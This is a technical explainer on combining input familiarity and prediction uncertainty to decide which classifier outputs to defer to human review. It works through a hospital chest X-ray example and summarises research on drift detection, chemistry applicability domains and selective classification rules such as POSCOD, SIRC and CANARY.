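If radiologists review only the X-rays with high uncertainty, they read 2,100 images and catch 460 errors, assuming they make no mistakes. The classifier handles the other 7,900 and gets 197 wrong. If the radiologists also review the 300 unfamiliar X-rays with low uncertainty, they catch another 45 errors, leaving 152 uncaught. Reviewing 300 random X-rays from the familiar, low-uncertainty group instead would catch only about 6.

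Uncertainty is still informative when X-rays are unfamiliar, since the model is wrong on 40% of those with high uncertainty and 15% of those with low uncertainty. A rule based on uncertainty already sends the high-uncertainty X-rays to a radiologist, but without another rule, nobody would review the 300 unfamiliar ones with low uncertainty. The hospital would not notice their 15% error rate in an average either, because the error rate across all 7,900 low-uncertainty cases is only 2.5%.

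### Unfamiliar inputs, low uncertainty and stable errors

The error rate can stay stable whether the classifier copes well with the unfamiliar X-rays or fails on them.

A random audit can miss a rise in errors on unfamiliar inputs because it includes too few of them. Suppose a model handles 7,900 X-rays automatically, 300 of which are unfamiliar, and its error rate on those 300 doubles from 15% to 30%. The error rate across all 7,900 then rises from 2.5% to 3.1%. A random audit of 400 would include only about 15 unfamiliar X-rays, and radiologists would expect to find about 12 errors in total instead of 10, a difference they couldn't distinguish from chance. If they instead labelled 60 of the 300 unfamiliar X-rays, they would expect 18 errors instead of 9, which is a clear difference.

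Late labels can also make the recent error rate look stable, so before relying on it, staff should check whether it includes any cases from after the inputs changed.

The audit may also be out of date. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a triage model each month on 90 men and 10 women, a mix that once matched its patients. Suppose the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, so the audit gives an error rate of 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of the patients, the true rate is 18.8%, but the audit still gives 9.2%. A hospital that always audits the same number of unfamiliar X-rays would make the same mistake unless it weighted the results by the current size of each group.

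The sensible response is to label a sample of these cases and defer the rest until the results are in. A small sample is not enough to clear them, because a group with a 15% error rate has a 20% chance of producing no errors in ten labelled cases. Even 2 errors in 100 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 7%. If a 7% error rate is acceptable, the hospital can let the classifier handle these X-rays again and add them to the reference images for the familiarity score.

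### Changed inputs and steady performance in practice

Kore and colleagues observed this kind of disagreement in whole batches of chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived. They used 239,235 images taken between 2016 and 2020 from 78,542 patients of Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They trained a classifier to recognise 14 findings, fine-tuning it on 10,000 images from early 2016. The pandemic changed the images because cloudy areas in both lungs became common from March 2020 and fewer patients came in with other diseases.

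The researchers compared four ways of noticing the change:

1. Track the classifier's performance, mainly its AUROC averaged over the findings.
2. Condense each image into 512 numbers with a separate network, and compare old and new batches by maximum mean discrepancy.
3. Run the same test on the classifier's 14 outputs.
4. Combine the image features and the outputs, and run the test on both together.

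The pandemic analysis used 500 images from each of two 30-day periods, with a 30-day gap between them, and moved both periods forward through time. When too few patients came in, the periods were lengthened until they contained enough images. The combined test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the average AUROC hardly changed.

The simplest explanation for why performance did not reveal the change is that the classifier remained about as good at its 14 findings as before. But COVID-19 was not one of those findings, so the AUROC could not show whether the classifier recognised it. The AUROC also depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, so it would not change if all the scores shifted together and made the hospital's threshold wrong.

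Averaging can hide changes too. In another experiment, Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site. Measures averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, while results for individual findings were more sensitive but also noisy. A program had extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and they warn that a change in patients can also affect such a program, which could hide a real loss of accuracy.

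The input tests also detected some changes in the mix of patients more easily than others. In other experiments, the researchers added one kind of patient to one of two batches of 4,000 images and repeated each test ten times. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they worry that such tests may protect some groups of patients better than others. When they added men, the test needed a 40% increase with 4,000 images and never came close to an alert with 500. COVID-19 triggered an alert with only 500 images, so it probably changed the images much more than a different mix of men and women does.

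In a second example, from computer security, Van Heeswijk's *Machine Learning in a Changing World* describes a classifier that labels computers as servers or as the machines of technical or non-technical staff. It uses the programs each computer runs, the web domains it visits and the types of files it opens. Over several months, these inputs changed noticeably, but accuracy and recall (the share of computers of a given type that the classifier identifies correctly) stayed high.

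Average uncertainty was more informative than input shift in this case. Van Heeswijk calculated the average entropy of the predictions for each class and found that it rose when recall fell. Around the turn of the year, recall dropped suddenly for every version of the model, and uncertainty peaked at the same time. Van Heeswijk gives no figure for the strength of the relationship and cautions that it may not hold for other uses. Uncertainty can stay low on unfamiliar inputs, so it is worth confirming the relationship for each model.

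The input tests at the hospital and the security company both detected a real change, but neither showed that predictions had got worse. Kore and colleagues recommend using such an alert to decide when to pay for new labels. The hospital then doesn't have to label large samples constantly, and it doesn't treat the alert as proof that the model has failed.

### Familiar inputs, low uncertainty and rising errors

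When errors rise among X-rays that look ordinary and receive confident predictions, the two case-level signals don't help. Suppose the new reporting standard raises the error rate in the example's familiar, low-uncertainty group from 2% to 8%. Radiologists who review the other three groups still catch the same 505 errors, so again only an audit reveals the rise.

The measured error rate can also rise without concept drift if X-rays are paired with the wrong diagnoses. The hospital's software might attach some X-rays to the wrong patients. The images would look no different from usual and the classifier might read them correctly, but the recorded diagnoses would belong to other people. Labels could also be wrong if the hospital uses a program to extract diagnoses from written reports. If the radiology department introduces a new report template and the program misreads it, the measured error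 rate rises although neither the patients nor the classifier's answers have changed. Kore and colleagues mention a subtler example. Earlier research found more negative language in the clinical notes of obese patients, so a program that reads notes might become less accurate if the hospital treated more of these patients.

To separate these causes, the hospital can give radiologists a sample of the recent "errors", mixed with correct predictions, and hide both the classifier's answer and the recorded diagnosis:

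- If the radiologists mostly agree with the classifier, the recorded diagnoses are suspect. The hospital should trace them back to the reports and check that each image belongs to the right patient.
- If they agree with the recorded diagnoses under the new reporting standard but with the classifier under the old one, the cause is concept drift.
- If they agree with the recorded diagnoses under both standards, the classifier is making new mistakes. The X-rays may then differ from the training data in a way that the familiarity score does not capture.

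The timing and location of the errors also help identify the cause. Errors that begin on one day suggest a software update or a new rule, and errors from one ward suggest a local fault. A slow rise in errors everywhere is more likely to come from a gradual change in patients or practice.

Until staff know the cause, the hospital should have radiologists audit more X-rays from the familiar, low-uncertainty group rather than lower the uncertainty threshold. A lower threshold would send radiologists more X-rays, but mostly ones that the classifier still reads correctly. If the audit confirms the rise in errors, the problem concerns the whole model, and the hospital may have to stop acting on its predictions for the affected cases.

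### Unfamiliar inputs, high uncertainty and stable errors

The signals may disagree because deferral is working. In the example, the classifier would get 80 of the 200 unfamiliar, uncertain X-rays wrong, but a radiologist reads all 200, so those errors don't count toward the error rate for automatic cases.

The error rate would remain stable even if the group grew. Suppose a new scanner adds 800 such X-rays, and the classifier would get 40% of them, or 320, wrong. Because all 800 go to radiologists, the automatic error rate stays at 2.5%, and the only visible change is 800 more reviews. A hospital should therefore track the number of deferrals as well as the error rate. If deferrals keep rising, the classifier is becoming less useful, even though patients are no worse off.

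The hospital can check whether deferral prevents errors by storing the classifier's prediction for each deferred case and comparing it with the final diagnosis. The reviews are worthwhile if 40% of these predictions are wrong. If only 2% are wrong, the classifier's uncertainty is too high for this kind of image, and retraining on the newly labelled X-rays might lower it and reduce the number of reviews.

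*Methodological Challenges in the Application of QSAR Models for Chemical Prioritization* describes a quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model, which predicts what a molecule does from its structure. The model predicted whether pollutants activate a receptor involved in toxic effects, and it marked some predictions as unreliable based on their probabilities. On data from another study, accuracy was 90% without the unreliable predictions and 72.5% with them, so many of the model's mistakes were among the predictions it had marked. However, these figures cover all uncertain predictions, not only those for unfamiliar molecules.

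### Keeping an error rate for each combination

Calculating the error rates in the example required knowing every correct answer. In practice, the hospital can estimate them by auditing cases from each group and updating the estimates as labels arrive. It can then use a group's estimated error rate, as well as the overall error rate, to decide how to handle the next X-ray in that group.

With few audited cases, the raw rate is unreliable. If radiologists audit three X-rays and find no errors, the raw rate is 0%, which nobody should believe. One solution is to start from a prior, an initial guess expressed as a number of imaginary cases:

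estimated error rate = (prior errors + audited errors) / (prior cases + audited cases)

Suppose the hospital's initial guess for unfamiliar X-rays with low uncertainty is 1 error in 10 cases. Radiologists then audit 40 and find 6 errors. Adding these to the initial guess gives an estimate of 7 errors in 50 cases, or 14%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 25%, so the hospital should keep auditing this group. After the three audits without errors, the same initial guess would have given an estimate of 1 in 13, or about 8%.

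The hospital could use these estimates to decide which groups to defer, for example by deferring every group whose estimated error rate is above 10%. The unfamiliar, low-uncertainty group would then go to radiologists. They would now label every case in the group, so the estimate would quickly become more precise. If it fell below the limit, the hospital could stop deferring the group. The right limit depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed error does.

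Old audits should count for less as time passes. Suppose the next 40 audits find 12 errors, a rate of 30%. If the hospital gives all cases equal weight, the estimate rises from 14% to 21%. If it first halves the old counts, from 7 errors in 50 to 3.5 in 25, the estimate becomes 15.5 / 65, or 24%. Halving the old counts makes the estimate respond faster but also vary more by chance.

Separate error rates can also give an early warning. Suppose that in the next 10,000 X-rays, 1,200 more are unfamiliar with low uncertainty and 1,200 fewer are familiar with low uncertainty. Using the old error rates of 15% for the unfamiliar group and 2% for the familiar one, the hospital can calculate that the error rate among automatic cases will rise from 2.5% to about 4.5%. It can do this as soon as the X-rays arrive, before it has any diagnoses. But the calculation assumes that the new unfamiliar X-rays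 resemble the earlier ones. If the earlier ones showed unusual implants and the new ones come from a faulty scanner, the old rate of 15% is of little use, and the hospital needs fresh labels.

### Estimating errors this way in chemistry

Chemists have used a similar approach for more than a decade. In drug discovery, a model predicts how strongly a molecule will act on a target in the body, and laboratory measurements later show how far off the prediction was. A model's applicability domain is the range of molecules for which chemists expect it to be reliable. No measurement can establish whether a molecule truly belongs to this domain. Aniceto and colleagues (2016) argue that a definition of the domain should be judged by whether it helps to identify reliable predictions.

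In 2012, the chemist Robert Sheridan proposed estimating the error of each prediction from three quantities: the molecule's similarity to the training data, the spread of predictions within a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), and the predicted value itself. He sorted past predictions into a three-dimensional grid of bins and used the size of the past errors in each bin to estimate the error of any new prediction that fell into it. The four groups of X-rays work the same way, with two dimensions and two levels in each.

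A grid soon becomes impractical as quantities are added. With five levels per quantity, three quantities give 125 bins, but seven give 78,125, most of which would be empty. In *Using random forest to model the domain applicability of another random forest model* (2013), Sheridan therefore replaced the grid with a second random forest that predicts the errors of the first. In tests on ten data sets, two of the seven quantities, the spread among the trees and the predicted value, were enough for a useful error estimate. Using only these two avoids comparing each new molecule with all the training molecules, which can be slow.

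That result suggests that familiarity adds little once a team has a good measure of uncertainty. But *The relative importance of domain applicability metrics for estimating prediction errors*, a later paper from the same line of research, finds that similarity to the nearest training molecule matters more when the training molecules are alike, for example because they all belong to one chemical series. It recommends relying on spread and predicted value alone only if the average similarity between pairs of training molecules is below 0.5.

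*Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds* (2019) reports a more serious failure in predicting melting points. As molecules became less similar to the training data, the spread of the ensemble's predictions at first grew, as it should. But for molecules with almost no similarity to the training data, the spread shrank again and failed to flag large errors. This may be because a decision tree can only return values based on its training data, so many trees may give a very unusual molecule similar default values. A score based on similarity to all the training molecules flagged these errors. On four further data sets, this score performed much better than the spread for molecules outside the domain, but slightly worse for those inside it.

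The findings from 2013 and 2019 are compatible if most of the test molecules in the 2013 work were fairly familiar. In the hospital example, the 300 unfamiliar, low-uncertainty X-rays account for only 45 of 657 errors. An error estimate that ignored familiarity would therefore do almost as well on average as one that included it, but would still be badly wrong about those 300 X-rays. For this reason, a team should test any combination of signals separately on unfamiliar cases.

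An input's similarity to the training data is often a poor guide to errors on its own. In *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure*, discarding the 75% of molecules least similar to the training data reduced the typical error only from 0.67 to 0.60. *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* found that, for random forests predicting whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, measures of the model's confidence identified its mistakes better than measures of how novel a molecule was.

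Recent work uses similarity differently, to judge whether the uncertainty estimate can be trusted. In *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) calculated the average distance from each new molecule to its three nearest training molecules. They placed the molecule outside the applicability domain if this distance exceeded about 95% of the distances expected among the training molecules. They then checked whether the uncertainty estimates were less well calibrated outside the domain than inside.

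Calibration can fail, as in one example where a model predicted how strongly molecules inhibit the enzyme COX-2, with intervals that should contain 68% of the measured values. The intervals contained 69% of the values for randomly chosen test molecules, but 61% for test molecules from different chemical clusters than the training data. The typical error was 26% larger on the second set, but the intervals were only 10% wider.

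Hosni and colleagues conclude that the distance usually separated more reliable uncertainty estimates from less reliable ones across their data sets. The support is stronger for some data sets than for others. The difference went in the expected direction for 60% to 95% of the 21 regression data sets, depending on the measure. For 12 classification data sets tested on later molecules, the range was 25% to 92%, and at most half showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. No difference was significant on another 12 classification data sets, which concerned toxicity, but only 4 to 20 molecules in each of those tests lay outside the domain, too few to give a clear answer.

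## Combining familiarity and uncertainty in one score for each case

Sorting X-rays into four groups treats an image that barely crosses a threshold the same as one far beyond it. A single score can instead rank every X-ray, so that radiologists read the riskiest ones first. To build this score, a team has to decide how much weight to give a confident prediction when the image is unfamiliar.

### The rule with the lowest expected cost

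Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for a classifier that receives two kinds of cases. Familiar cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and outliers come from some other distribution. Whether a case is an outlier depends only on where it comes from, whatever its familiarity score. The rule weighs three costs:

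- c_in for deferring a familiar case
- c_out for accepting an outlier, which means acting on the classifier's prediction
- 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting a familiar case that the classifier gets wrong

The densities p_in(x) and p_out(x) measure how common an X-ray like x is among familiar cases and among outliers. If p(x) is the highest class probability, the classifier has a chance of 1 − p(x) of misreading a familiar X-ray. The expected costs of the two decisions are then

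accept: (1 − c_in − c_out) × p_in(x) × (1 − p(x)) + c_out × p_out(x)

defer: c_in × p_in(x)

The hospital should defer when accepting costs more. Dividing both lines by p_in(x) gives the rule: defer when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p(x)) + c_out × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in

The first term is the penalty for a likely mistake on a familiar case. The second contains the density ratio, which is how many times more common such an X-ray is among outliers than among familiar cases. The right side is the penalty for deferring a case. If an X-ray could never occur among familiar cases, p_in(x) is zero and the hospital should always defer it.

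Two simpler rules are special cases. If accepted outliers carry no penalty, c_out is zero and the rule becomes 1 − p(x) > c_in / (1 − c_in). This is a fixed confidence threshold, called Chow's rule. If mistakes on familiar cases carry no penalty, c_in and c_out add up to 1, the first term disappears, and the hospital defers when the density ratio exceeds c_in / c_out.

### Three X-rays

Suppose c_in = 0.10 and c_out = 0.05, which leaves a weight of 0.85 for mistakes on familiar cases.

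| Highest probability | Density ratio | Mistake term | Outlier term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.0255 | 0.025 | 0.0505 | Accept |
| 0.97 | 3 | 0.0255 | 0.150 | 0.1755 | Defer |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.1275 | 0.025 | 0.1525 | Defer |

The classifier is equally confident about the first two X-rays, which differ only in density ratio. Because the terms are added, high confidence can shrink the mistake term to zero without reducing the outlier term. With these costs, any X-ray with a ratio above 2 goes to a radiologist, even if the classifier is completely certain. Below 2, the confidence needed to avoid review rises as the X-ray becomes less familiar, from 0.91 at a ratio of 0.5 to 0.97 at a ratio of 1.5.

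The sum adds nothing extra when the signals disagree. An X-ray with a ratio of 3 and a confidence of 0.60 scores 0.49, compared with 0.1755 for the confident one. An unfamiliar X-ray with low uncertainty is no riskier than an equally unfamiliar one that the classifier is unsure about, but the low uncertainty is a warning sign because a confidence threshold would let the image through.

The three weights also reflect how common each kind of case is, so even a c_out as small as 0.05 can matter. If 5% of the hospital's X-rays are outliers, these weights make accepting one outlier slightly worse than misreading one familiar X-ray, and about ten times as bad as reviewing one. An X-ray with a ratio of 3 then has only a 14% chance of being an outlier, but the hospital still defers it because a 14% chance of accepting an outlier is worse than a review.

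The rule applies the penalty c_out to every accepted outlier, even when the prediction is right. This suits a disease absent from the training data, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong. It is less suitable for images from a new scanner, since the classifier may still classify most of them correctly.

### When a class is missing from the training data

Narasimhan and colleagues consider a classifier trained without examples of one of the classes it will encounter, and a hospital that cares only about catching that class. The best rule is to defer when confidence is *above* a threshold that differs from case to case, which seems to reverse the ordinary practice of deferring when confidence is low.

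Suppose the classifier learned to recognise normal chests and pneumonia, but some of the hospital's patients have tuberculosis. Since the classifier has no class for tuberculosis, it divides all the probability between normal and pneumonia. Suppose also that, given the consequences of each choice, it is best to defer whenever the true probability of tuberculosis is above 30%.

| | X-ray A | X-ray B |
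|---|---|---|
| True probability of a normal chest | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| True probability of pneumonia | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| True probability of tuberculosis | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Classifier's confidence in pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Case-dependent threshold | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Best decision | Defer | Accept |

The classifier's confidence in pneumonia on A is 0.45 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.90. Leaving out tuberculosis doubles the probability of pneumonia on A but raises it only from 0.54 to 0.60 on B. The threshold is the true probability of pneumonia divided by 0.70, so confidence exceeds it exactly when the probability of tuberculosis is above 30%. An ordinary confidence rule would defer B before A, but A should be deferred first.

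This result doesn't justify sending a hospital's most confident cases to radiologists, because the threshold depends on true probabilities, including that of the missing disease, that the hospital doesn't know. On an X-ray with a 93% probability of pneumonia and 5% of tuberculosis, the threshold would be above 1, so the hospital would accept the prediction. The result does show that confidence among the known classes may give no information about an unknown one. If a normal chest and pneumonia are equally likely, the classifier's confidence is 0.50 whether the probability of tuberculosis is 2% or 98%. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that any fixed confidence threshold gives the wrong decision for some class probabilities.

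### What familiar data cannot show

To use the optimal rule, the hospital needs the ratio of two densities, one for familiar cases and one for outliers, which it may never have seen. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that this ratio cannot be learned from familiar data alone.

They set up the problem a little differently. The hospital fixes the share of familiar cases that the system must accept, then minimises a weighted sum of two quantities: the error rate among accepted familiar cases and the share of outliers accepted. This version has the advantage that nobody needs to know how common outliers are. The best score again adds the two parts:

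score(x) = (1 − p(x)) + weight × p_out(x) / p_in(x)

The weight depends on the costs and on the required share of accepted cases.

According to the theorem, no learning method trained only on familiar data is guaranteed to come close to the best rule for every possible kind of outlier, however much familiar data it has. The only exception is the trivial case where the method has just one way of choosing which cases to accept, so there is nothing to learn.

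Suppose two kinds of X-ray are equally common in the training data, the classifier is equally confident about both, and the hospital can defer only one kind. It should defer whichever kind looks more like the outliers it will encounter. The training data are the same whichever kind that is, so a method that uses only those data must make the same choice in both situations and will be wrong in one of them.

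Familiarity scores can still work well, but only under the assumption that outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs. The density ratio is then highest where training examples are rarest, and those inputs also get the lowest familiarity scores. The assumption fails for outliers that resemble a common kind of training image. Franc and colleagues conclude that a method needs either an explicit assumption about the data or some evidence about the outliers.

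### Learning the ratio from unlabelled deployment data

A hospital that has run its classifier for a few months already has such evidence, because its recent X-rays contain both familiar cases and outliers. Nobody has to label them. Franc and colleagues use them in a method called POSCOD:

1. Train the classifier on labelled familiar data as usual, and use 1 − softmax confidence as its chance of error.
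2. Combine the training images with recent unlabelled images, and train a second classifier to tell the two sets apart from the first network's features.
3. Estimate what share of the recent images are outliers, and use it to convert the second classifier's output into a density ratio.
4. Add the chance of error and the weighted ratio, and set the threshold so that the system accepts the required share of familiar images.

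The conversion in step 3 matters because most recent images may be perfectly ordinary. If q is how many times more common an image is in the recent set than in the training set, and π is the share of outliers in the recent set, then

p_out(x) / p_in(x) = (q − (1 − π)) / π

Suppose 5% of recent X-rays are outliers and one kind of X-ray is 1.10 times as common in the recent set as in the training set. The density ratio is (1.10 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 3, which is enough to defer the X-ray under the costs used above. An ordinary classifier for telling two sets apart can assign a probability arbitrarily close to 1 that an image belongs to the training set, which would be correct only if every recent image were an outlier. POSCOD's second classifier has an extra parameter that limits this probability and also provides the estimate of π.

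The example also shows that a small error can change the ratio substantially when outliers are rare. If the two sets are equally large, an image that is 1.10 times as common in the recent set has a 52.4% chance of coming from it. An estimate of 51.2% would make q 1.05 and the ratio 2 instead of 3. In their main experiment, Franc and colleagues used recent sets in which half the images were outliers, which makes the ratio much easier to estimate. They report that the advantage held over a wide range of outlier shares. Their method also requires that no part of the outlier group be a sample of familiar cases, since no method could then separate the two.

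Narasimhan and colleagues also tested a rule that learns the ratio from a mixture of familiar and outlying images, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. When the training and test outliers came from the same collection, the rule was the best of 11 methods on five of seven test sets. When they came from different collections, it was the best in only three of ten comparisons, and rules that had seen no outliers often did better. A ratio learned from a hospital's past outliers may therefore work poorly on outliers from a new scanner.

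### Counting errors caught instead of outliers found

How these rules compare depends on what counts as a success. Researchers used to test familiarity scores mainly by how well they separated outliers from familiar images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, objected that the stated purpose of most of this work was to catch a classifier's mistakes, which is a different task.

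They illustrate the difference with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. It might receive a picture of a kind of ape that was absent from its training data. People can disagree about whether the picture is an outlier, but the answer "ape" is correct. A test based on outlier labels may still penalise a score for accepting the picture, and it rewards a score for accepting a familiar picture of a bear that the classifier calls an ape.

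The earlier example of 10,000 X-rays shows how much finding outliers can differ from catching errors. Suppose radiologists have time to read 500. A perfect outlier detector would send them all 500 unfamiliar X-rays, which contain 125 errors. Another rule might send the 200 unfamiliar X-rays with high uncertainty and 300 familiar ones with high uncertainty. It would find only 200 of the 500 outliers, but radiologists would catch about 140 errors.

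Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate among accepted cases as the threshold moves from accepting every case to accepting almost none. They used it to compare methods from four fields that had rarely been tested against each other, on data that included tissue slides, wildlife photographs and artificially damaged images. Plain softmax confidence performed best overall. This 2022 result does not cover the newer combined rules, but it explains why researchers now usually compare such rules with softmax confidence.

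The two goals coincide for diseases absent from the training data, because every prediction is wrong. They differ most for changes that don't affect the correct answer, such as a new scanner.

### Adding or multiplying

SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), which Xia and Bouganis introduced in 2022, combines confidence with a familiarity score s(x) by multiplying:

SIRC(x) = (1 − p(x)) × (1 + e^(−b(s(x) − a)))

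A higher s(x) means a more familiar image, and the hospital defers cases with a high result. The constants a and b come from the average and spread of the familiarity score on familiar data. On a familiar image, the second factor is close to 1, so the result is close to 1 − p(x). On an unfamiliar image, the factor is larger, which raises the result.

The weakness of multiplying is that high confidence can cancel out unfamiliarity. Suppose the hospital defers X-rays that score above 0.10, and an unfamiliar image has a factor of 5. If the model's confidence is 0.97, the image scores 0.15 and goes to a radiologist, but at 0.99 it scores 0.05 and is not deferred. The optimal rule, which uses a sum, would defer the image in both cases if the density ratio were above 2. Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues show that a product of this kind cannot be the best rule in general.

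Franc and colleagues compared the two forms on an ImageNet classifier. For each test set, they averaged the error rate among accepted familiar images with the share of outliers accepted, then averaged the result over all levels of acceptance. The table gives these averages in per cent, and lower is better.

| Rule | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Texture | OpenImages-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
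| Softmax confidence alone | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| Learned density ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| SIRC with the learned ratio | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| POSCOD, the sum with the learned ratio | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

The learned ratio alone was worse than confidence on four of the five sets, because it doesn't help catch ordinary mistakes on familiar images. Adding the ratio and confidence together cut the average risk by roughly 40% to 65% compared with confidence alone. But POSCOD had learned from unlabelled outliers in the same collections as the test images, whereas softmax confidence uses no outliers. The hospital could therefore see a similar improvement if future outliers resemble recent ones.

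SIRC used the same learned ratio, so its comparison with POSCOD is fairer, but much of SIRC's disadvantage may come from the standard way of setting a and b. In a related test, Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from pure outliers and chose each rule's constants using the test images, which nobody could do in practice. SIRC's result on SSB-hard improved from 13.24 to 6.59, close to the sum's 5.88. SIRC did slightly better than the sum on NINCO. A large gap remained only on Texture, with 7.45 for SIRC and 4.23 for the sum.

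Multiplying also helps when the familiarity score is poor. Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the density ratio in the sum with existing scores, so that no outliers were required. On an ImageNet classifier, the sum with a residual score gave the best result on five of eight test sets. With a score based on the total size of the features, the sum did worse than softmax confidence on all eight. On photographs of celebrities, the sum with this score had a risk of 0.337, compared with 0.241 for confidence alone. SIRC, which multiplies the scores, never differed from confidence by more than 0.012 when it used the same feature score.

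The likely reason is a mismatch in scale. The optimal rule adds a probability to a density ratio, and a familiarity score is neither. If its values are too large or rise for the wrong images, they can overwhelm the confidence term. Franc and colleagues also found that SIRC sometimes beat the sum when both used existing familiarity scores. A hospital with recent data to estimate the density ratio has good reason to use the sum. Without such data, it should first check on its own labelled cases that the sum does better than confidence alone.

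### Two separate thresholds

The simplest way to combine familiarity and confidence is to set a separate threshold for each and accept a case only if it passes both. Staff can see why the system deferred each case, and nobody has to put the two signals on a common scale.

The drawback of separate tests is that they never add two moderate warnings together. Suppose the hospital accepts X-rays with a confidence of at least 0.90 and a density ratio below 2. An X-ray with a confidence of 0.90 and a ratio of 1.9 passes both tests, though its sum under the earlier costs is 0.18, above the limit of 0.10. An X-ray with a confidence of 0.89 and a ratio of 0.05 fails the confidence test, though its sum of 0.096 is below the limit.

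In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of thresholds and proposed two measures for them. DS-F1 ("DS" stands for double scoring) is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. The F1 score balances precision, the share of accepted cases that are familiar and correctly classified, with recall, the share of familiar cases that are accepted and correctly classified. DS-AURC extends the area under the risk-coverage curve. For each share of familiar cases accepted, it uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest error rate, counting every accepted outlier as an error.

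Both measures use the thresholds that work best on the test data. One threshold can be set so low that every case passes it, so a pair of scores can never do worse than one of them alone. Li and colleagues present this as a guarantee, but it follows from how the thresholds are chosen and is not evidence that a second score helps in use. The size of the improvement is more informative. The table gives DS-AURC as an average error rate, first for confidence alone and then for confidence combined with whichever second score helped most.

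| Familiar data and network | Shift | Confidence alone | With best second score | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Near | 20.2% | 19.6% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Far | 36.8% | 31.3% | 15% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | Near | 24.1% | 22.6% | 6% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-B | Far | 9.8% | 7.7% | 21% |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | Near | 16.8% | 14.6% | 13% |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | Far | 4.8% | 3.9% | 18% |

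Li and colleagues conclude that adding a second score brings clear gains on far shifts but only marginal ones on near shifts. Results from the first two networks support this. On DINOv3, the largest of the three, the gain on near shifts was not much smaller than the gain on far shifts in relative terms, and it was larger in percentage points. Better features may make familiarity scores more useful for near shifts, but one network is not enough to establish this.

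Training the classifier differently sometimes helped more than adding a second score. Li and colleagues' training recipe, SURE+, combines stronger changes to the training images with methods that make training more stable. On CIFAR-100, with confidence as the only score, it reduced the average error rate to 17.3% on near shifts and 31.4% on far ones. The near result is much better than any second score achieved on the ordinary network, and the far result is about as good as the best of them. With DINOv3, however, adding a second score helped more on near shifts, where the error rate was 14.6% for ordinary training with the best second score and 15.6% for SURE+ with confidence alone.

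In an experiment closer to real use, Li and colleagues chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 outliers, then applied them to new CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4 with confidence alone, 24.9 with a familiarity score alone and 26.0 with both. Choosing the thresholds on the new images would have raised the combined result to 31.9, a gain of almost six points and several times what the second score added. The best confidence threshold fell from 0.93 to 0.37 when the outliers changed, so a hospital would need to revisit its thresholds when its own outliers change.

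### CANARY

Many familiarity scores add little to confidence because they measure much the same thing. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested this by varying one part of a feature distance at a time. On one vision transformer, comparing each image only with training images of its predicted class, instead of with all of them, raised the AUROC for detecting mistakes by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with softmax confidence, the gain shrank to about 0.2 points.

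Their explanation is that training pushes the features of different classes apart. An image far from its predicted class is often close to another class, so the classifier's confidence is already low. Distances in the full feature space therefore mostly repeat the information in the confidence score. The useful additional information comes from the residual, the part of the features outside the main directions of variation.

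CANARY, the detector that Shin and Kim built on this finding, needs no outliers and no further training of the network:

1. Find the main directions of variation in the features of correctly classified training images, usually 512 of them, and keep only the residual of each image.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest one among training images of the predicted class.
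3. Convert this distance into a percentile, s_r, which is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance.
4. Convert confidence in the same way into s_m, the share of correctly classified validation images whose confidence is no higher.
5. Calculate S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, and defer the images with the lowest S.

Percentiles put both signals on a scale from 0 to 1, which avoids adding a probability to an arbitrary distance. Since ln 1 is zero, the highest possible confidence removes one penalty but leaves the other unchanged. In this respect, CANARY is closer to the optimal sum than to SIRC's product.

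The value of w determines how much the second penalty matters. Shin and Kim chose w using ordinary validation images and got values between 0.70 and 0.95 for their five main networks. The table shows three invented X-rays with two values of w from that range.

| X-ray | s_m | s_r | S with w = 0.80 | S with w = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Confident but very unusual | 0.90 | 0.001 | −1.47 | −0.45 |
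| Unsure but typical | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.98 | −2.22 |

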